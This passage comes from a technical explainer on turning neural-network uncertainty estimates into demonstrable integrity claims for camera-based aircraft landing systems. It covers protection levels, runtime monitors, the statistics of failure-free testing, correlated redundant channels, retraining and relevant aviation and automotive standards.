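σ is the standard deviation of the calculated position in that direction, and k is a multiplier that depends on the permitted risk. In the other term, which covers faults, λ is the largest disagreement between corners that the check could miss with more than the allowed probability, and g is how far the most harmful fault would shift the position per unit of disagreement.

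The team simulated a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with a standard deviation of one pixel in each corner coordinate and an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000. With the aircraft 2 kilometres away, the protection level along the approach was over 700 metres, because the view from straight ahead gives little information about distance and a small change in the aircraft's pitch looks much like a change in distance. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the protection level fell below 140 metres.

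More reference points also lower the protection level. At 1 kilometre, the protection level along the approach was over 400 metres with four points and about 32 metres with 20. With an alert limit of 40 metres, only the system with 20 points would be available. The protection level is also proportional to the pixel noise, so a camera and network with half the noise would halve it. Here, reducing a source of uncertainty makes the system available more often at the same permitted risk.

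These figures depend on assumptions about the network's faults. Satellite operators can estimate how often a signal is faulty from years of records. Bruvik and colleagues had no such records for runway corners, so they assumed that each corner is faulty once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. Four corners are only enough to handle one faulty corner at a time, but under these assumptions the chance of two faults at once is negligible, about 6 in 100 million.

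But misjudging the far end of the runway moves two corners at once, as in the 184-metre case. If this happened once in 10,000 images, the risk would be ten times the permitted level. The consistency check might still detect it, but the protection level for four corners does not bound the resulting error. A protection level that covers two faulty points requires at least five points. The team plans to measure real fault rates and test the method on real runway images.

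A system can also discard only the doubtful points instead of the whole output. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) examines how removing uncertain runway points affects calibration. With only four corners, discarding one leaves six coordinates to solve for six unknowns, so none are left over for the consistency check. The paper also describes sending the camera-based position to a Kalman filter, software that combines measurements from several instruments over time. The filter can run for a while without the camera if the other instruments are working.

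### Combining several monitors

No single check covers every fault, so Forsberg and colleagues propose surrounding the main network with monitors that have different tasks. Pre-processing software merges pictures from a visible-light camera and two infrared cameras, and the main network looks for the runway.

| Monitor | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | Brief hardware faults that corrupt the main network's calculations |
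| Uncertainty estimator, with a monitor of its own | False and missed detections |
| History monitor | Outputs that do not fit the previous ones |
| Conventional software that finds the runway's outline | A runway position that does not fit the visible edges |

The design also includes a second, redundant system and a global monitor. The check based on the runway's outline could be especially useful because it does not learn from examples, so gaps in the training data cannot affect it. However, it may still fail in the same haze as the main network.

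More monitors also mean more false alarms. If five independent monitors each reject 1 per cent of correct outputs, together they reject about 4.9 per cent. Forsberg and colleagues built only a small part of the design and expected a complete version to be extremely difficult to build. They concluded that neural networks are worth using in safety-critical systems only where they bring the greatest benefit.

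### Choosing the reaction by source

Once the system has rejected an output, the source of the uncertainty can help determine what it should do next. Suppose the near end of the runway is 2 kilometres ahead and looks blurred, so the detector is uncertain about the position of one corner. If the system waits 10 seconds, the aircraft comes 700 metres closer and the near end appears about 1.5 times as wide in the image, which may be enough to locate the corner. An infrared camera might show the corner immediately.

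If the uncertainty comes from unfamiliar markings, a closer picture may not resolve the networks' disagreement, because it shows the same markings more sharply. By then, the system has used up 10 of the 29 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway. It would have been better to alert the pilot immediately, since the pilot may well recognise the markings. Another model can help if its training data included runways with such markings, but a second network trained on the same 22 runways probably has the same weakness.

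The diagnosis can be wrong, since estimates of noise often also respond to missing training data. The system might then keep taking new pictures of a runway that it will never recognise. Engineers can limit the harm with a fixed deadline. For example, the system could take new pictures until the aircraft is 1.5 kilometres away and then alert the pilot, whatever the suspected source of the uncertainty. If it rejected an output at 2 kilometres, a wrong diagnosis would delay the alert by about 7 seconds. The system would still reject the uncertain output in the meantime, so safety would depend more on detecting the uncertainty and leaving the pilot enough time than on identifying its source correctly.

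## From lower uncertainty to a demonstrated integrity claim

After engineers have traced an uncertainty to its source, acted on it and made the runway detector more accurate, they still have to show that the landing system qualifies for a higher integrity level or has a smaller integrity risk. This claim concerns rare and dangerous errors, but the usual measures of uncertainty are averages over all images.

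### An average can improve while the danger grows

Suppose again that one approach in 1,000 passes a taxiway that resembles the runway, and that the detector marks the taxiway half the time. The system rejects outputs with high entropy. Engineers then retrain the detector on many more ordinary runways, which makes it more accurate on those runways and more confident on every image.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
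|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, ordinary approaches | 0.20 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Average entropy, approaches with such a taxiway | 0.90 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Average entropy, all approaches | 0.201 bits | 0.100 bits |
| Harmless corner errors, share of all approaches | 1% | 0.5% |
| Taxiway errors that the system rejects | 80% | 20% |
| Taxiway errors that reach the guidance | 1 in 10,000 approaches | 4 in 10,000 approaches |

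The average uncertainty and the harmless errors both halve, but the dangerous error becomes four times as frequent. Approaches with such a taxiway contribute less than half a per cent of the average entropy, so what happens on them barely affects the average.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, observed a related problem in an ensemble that detects cars with lidar. Using clear-weather recordings, they chose an uncertainty threshold meant to keep the average share of wrong detections among accepted detections below 10 per cent. When they applied the same threshold in rain, that share rose from about 9 to 17 per cent.

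The uncertainty estimate separated wrong detections from correct ones at least as well in rain as in clear weather. A wrong detection had a higher uncertainty than a correct one 85.6 per cent of the time in rain, compared with 84.4 per cent in clear weather. But 42 per cent of detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33 per cent in clear weather, so more wrong detections passed the threshold. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the increase in errors.

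### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is about e^(−np). This chance is 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that a landing system fails at most once in 1,000 landings takes about 3,000 landings without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

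Civil aviation's most critical systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

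Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

The trials also have to be independent, and pictures from one drive or landing are not. When Patel and Jung counted every lidar frame as an independent trial, 168 of their 240 tests determined whether a threshold met its limit. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 did. By their formula, testing a 1 per cent limit takes at least 368 independent recordings, in addition to those used to choose the threshold. One of their datasets provided 67 test recordings, at most 12 of them in rain.

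### Why finding and fixing faults does not shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the faults they find and repair. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs, and that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

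Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

They also calculated how confident someone who starts with no opinion about a program should be after it has run without failing. After t hours without a failure, that person should give the program only a 50 per cent chance of running another t hours without one. Neither paper's statistical argument depends on how a program works inside, so both arguments apply to neural networks.

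### From a safety objective to a requirement on the network

Some safety objectives are modest enough to test directly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so the system is allowed to miss it in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Showing by test that the system meets this objective would take 15,000 operations without a miss.

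Pai instead derives a requirement for single images. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, independently each time, the chance of 7 or more misses is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12

which is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of what the objective allows. The network would still meet the objective if it missed 12.4 per cent. Pai calculates that showing this with a suitable margin takes 26,393 independent images, which are far easier to collect than taxi operations.

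The calculation depends on misses being independent. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images. The average miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.09 per cent, well within the requirement, but the system now misses about 10 signs in 10,000, five times the objective. A test of average performance on single images would not reveal this increase in missed signs.

### Starting from earlier evidence

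Engineers usually know something before a test begins, perhaps from experience with similar systems, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior belief. The paper therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the part of their belief that they can justify, and the method selects the least favourable prior distribution that fits it.

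Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident before testing that the failure rate is at most one in 10 billion hours. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it is at most one in a billion. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one in 10 billion and the other 10 per cent just above one in a billion. The odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each failure-free hour makes the better rate slightly more plausible, and t hours multiply the odds by

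exp(0.9 × t / 1,000,000,000)

The engineers therefore need about 830 million failure-free hours. The table shows how this depends on their initial confidence.

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A feasible test adds almost no confidence in such a low failure rate, so the engineers must already have nearly all the confidence they want before testing. The method is more useful for moderate claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high initial confidence could make it feasible to test an autonomous vehicle.

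A good record with earlier products justifies less confidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule of succession to a development method that has always succeeded. After ten successes, the rule still gives an 8 per cent chance that the method will fail on the next product, even if that product closely resembles the earlier ones.

Engineers can also gather evidence in service, starting with a few vehicles and adding more as confidence grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that ties each stage of such a deployment to a conservative prediction of safe operation. Starting with a few vehicles limits the number of people exposed early on, but somebody must still accept less certainty about safety for the first flights.

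### Simulation and staged tests

Computers can simulate far more hours than aircraft can fly. Ten thousand computers, each simulating 100 hours of flight per hour, would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this progress and reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting one numerical limit for all software. But they point out that with so many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test software can be trusted, including the part that decides whether each output is correct.

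Even a small doubt about the simulator matters when the limit is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits a condition that causes a dangerous failure once in 100,000 hours, that possibility alone adds an expected rate of one failure in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. Running the same simulator for more hours does not reduce this added rate.

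A more targeted approach is to stage a rare situation many times. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which engineers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track. If they see no failures, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in at most 0.3 per cent of such situations. If the situation arises once in a million hours, it then causes at most three failures in a billion hours. A thousand trials can thus support a claim of a very low failure rate for that situation alone, provided that engineers know how often it arises and can stage it realistically.

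Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace part of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random tests with symbolic reasoning, which can establish the result for whole regions of possible inputs at once. For neural networks, formal proofs currently cover only small subsets or simplified versions of the possible inputs, and someone still has to show that those inputs represent real runway images.

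### Redundant channels

Engineers can also reach a low failure rate by combining systems that each have a higher one. If a visible-light detector and an infrared detector each fail on one landing in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one landing in a million. Engineers can test each detector with a few thousand landings and multiply the measured failure rates.

Bad weather can ruin this calculation even if the two detectors have no parts or training data in common. Suppose each fails on 1 in 10,000 clear landings and 9 in 100 hazy ones, and 1 per cent of landings are hazy. Each detector's overall failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. But if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both fail is

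0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² ≈ 0.000081

Both detectors fail on 81 landings in a million instead of one. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason why separately written programs fail together: when one program fails, the input is more likely to be difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

For two channels with the same failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between their failures, the general formula is

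P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, even a small correlation removes most of the benefit.

| Correlation | Both fail, per million landings | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 times |

The correlation in the haze example is only about 0.08. Two networks trained on the same runways could be more strongly correlated, because their training data has the same gaps and wrong labels.

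Butler and Finelli show why no feasible test can establish that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote on each output, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the voting system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. If two programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often, but a year of testing has about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure. To rule out such failures, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as a single system with the same reliability target.

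Experiments with less reliable programs support this concern. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on one million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid having to measure the dependence between two channels' failures. They pair a highly reliable channel with a second that engineers have reason to believe may be free of faults. A faultless channel never fails, however difficult the input, so both channels can fail only if the second contains a fault. If the first fails on one landing in 10,000 and the chance of any fault in the second is 1 per cent, the chance that both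 fail is at most one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the engineers' doubts about the two channels are unrelated.

A runway detector could not be the possibly faultless channel, because nobody can fully specify its task. A small conventional program might qualify if it only had to abandon the landing when the camera's position left a permitted corridor. It would help only with errors it can detect, and would miss the error if the detector mistook a parallel taxiway inside the corridor for the runway.

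### Doubt about the evidence itself

A calculated failure rate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Suppose a detector fails on 0.01 per cent of clear landings and 5 per cent of hazy ones. If 1 per cent of the test landings are hazy, the measured failure rate is about 0.06 per cent. If 10 per cent of real landings are hazy, the actual rate is about 0.51 per cent. A larger test with the same mix of weather would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) models how often different conditions occur, so that engineers can choose test cases to match.

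Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine the gap between the estimated and the actual failure rate with an assurance argument. This is a structured set of claims in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. Following an approach by Hawkins and colleagues, they add separate arguments for why anyone should have confidence in three parts of it. For a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, these parts raise the following questions:

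- **Context:** Have the engineers defined the familiar conditions well enough to know which images are unfamiliar?
- **Evidence:** Do the monitor's test results indicate how it will perform on the unfamiliar images that it will meet in use?
- **Inference:** Do unfamiliar images cause enough of the failures for the monitor to make the system noticeably safer?

Burton and Herd grade the remaining doubt on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest two levels concern randomness and statistical confidence. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, and the fourth concerns whether the engineers understand the situation well enough to interpret it. A confidence interval covers only the lowest two. A monitor might reject 95 per cent of 10,000 unfamiliar test images, with a very narrow confidence interval around that rate, and still miss most of the unfamiliar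 images that occur in flight.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the doubt by changing the task. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian detector whose developers cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like. The developers could require it to detect all obstacles, human or not, or restrict where the vehicle operates. Otherwise, they have to keep collecting observations after release.

Some methods combine all doubts into one confidence score, but Burton and Herd caution that its inputs are themselves uncertain and subjective. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, also expect expert judgement to remain part of safety claims, because these claims are rarely certain.

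Doubt about a claimed failure rate can add more to the estimated risk than the rate itself. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent confident that a system fails on at most one landing in a million, but know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong. A cautious estimate must then assume that, if they are wrong, it fails every time. This puts the chance that the next landing fails at about 1 per cent, almost all of which comes from the chance that the engineers are wrong.

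### What a retrained network inherits

Retraining a network replaces the program the engineers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* counts tests towards a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Retraining can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to conventional software can do this, with no limit on how much harm the fault does.

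Engineers can keep much of the safety case. The hazard analysis and the operational design domain usually stay the same, and they can reuse test images that have not influenced training. But they have to remeasure the failure rate, calibration and diagnostic coverage, and the old rejection threshold may no longer suit the new uncertainty estimates. Burton and Herd also want evidence that improving one property has not caused an unacceptable loss in another.

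Discarding all earlier operating experience may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving it partial weight when a vehicle moves to a new environment, and researchers have developed related methods for software changes. As a simplified example, suppose the old detector completed 3,000 landings without a failure and the new one has completed 500.

| Weight of each old landing | Equivalent landings | Upper bound on the failure rate |
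|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 0.2 | 1,100 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 3,500 | 0.09% |

The engineers have to justify the weight, because the landings themselves do not determine it.

Frequent retraining therefore makes strong claims about each version harder to support. If a fleet makes 120,000 landings a month and receives a new detector every month, a month without failures can support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 40,000 landings, unless some evidence from earlier versions carries over. Each update may reduce the true failure rate but leave less evidence that it has done so.

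### What standards and regulators ask

No single standard gives a method for converting a neural network's uncertainty estimate into an integrity level. The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one failure in 100 million hours at level D, but none for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following the procedures for a given integrity level proves about a system's failure rate.

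ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in glare. It requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Engineers must also evaluate how the system responds to conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. Patel and Jung point out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others.

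ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. If a network meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this limitation and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. The document also treats nearly identical images in the training and test data as a lack of independence. Patel and Jung based their October 2026 analysis on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and left the permitted error rate to the safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

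ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers artificial intelligence in safety functions across industries. It groups AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply requirements and guidance.

In aviation, established software guidelines also rely on development procedures instead of failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to require numerical safety objectives for components that contain neural networks, but found that the available guidance did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from those objectives. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a network generalises, and for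 measures against the remaining risk where they cannot explain the network's behaviour well enough. EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications in November 2025.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no general failure rate, and most of its requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles. EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write new rules under the existing aviation and vehicle laws. The decisive requirements for a camera-based landing system would therefore come from aviation regulators.
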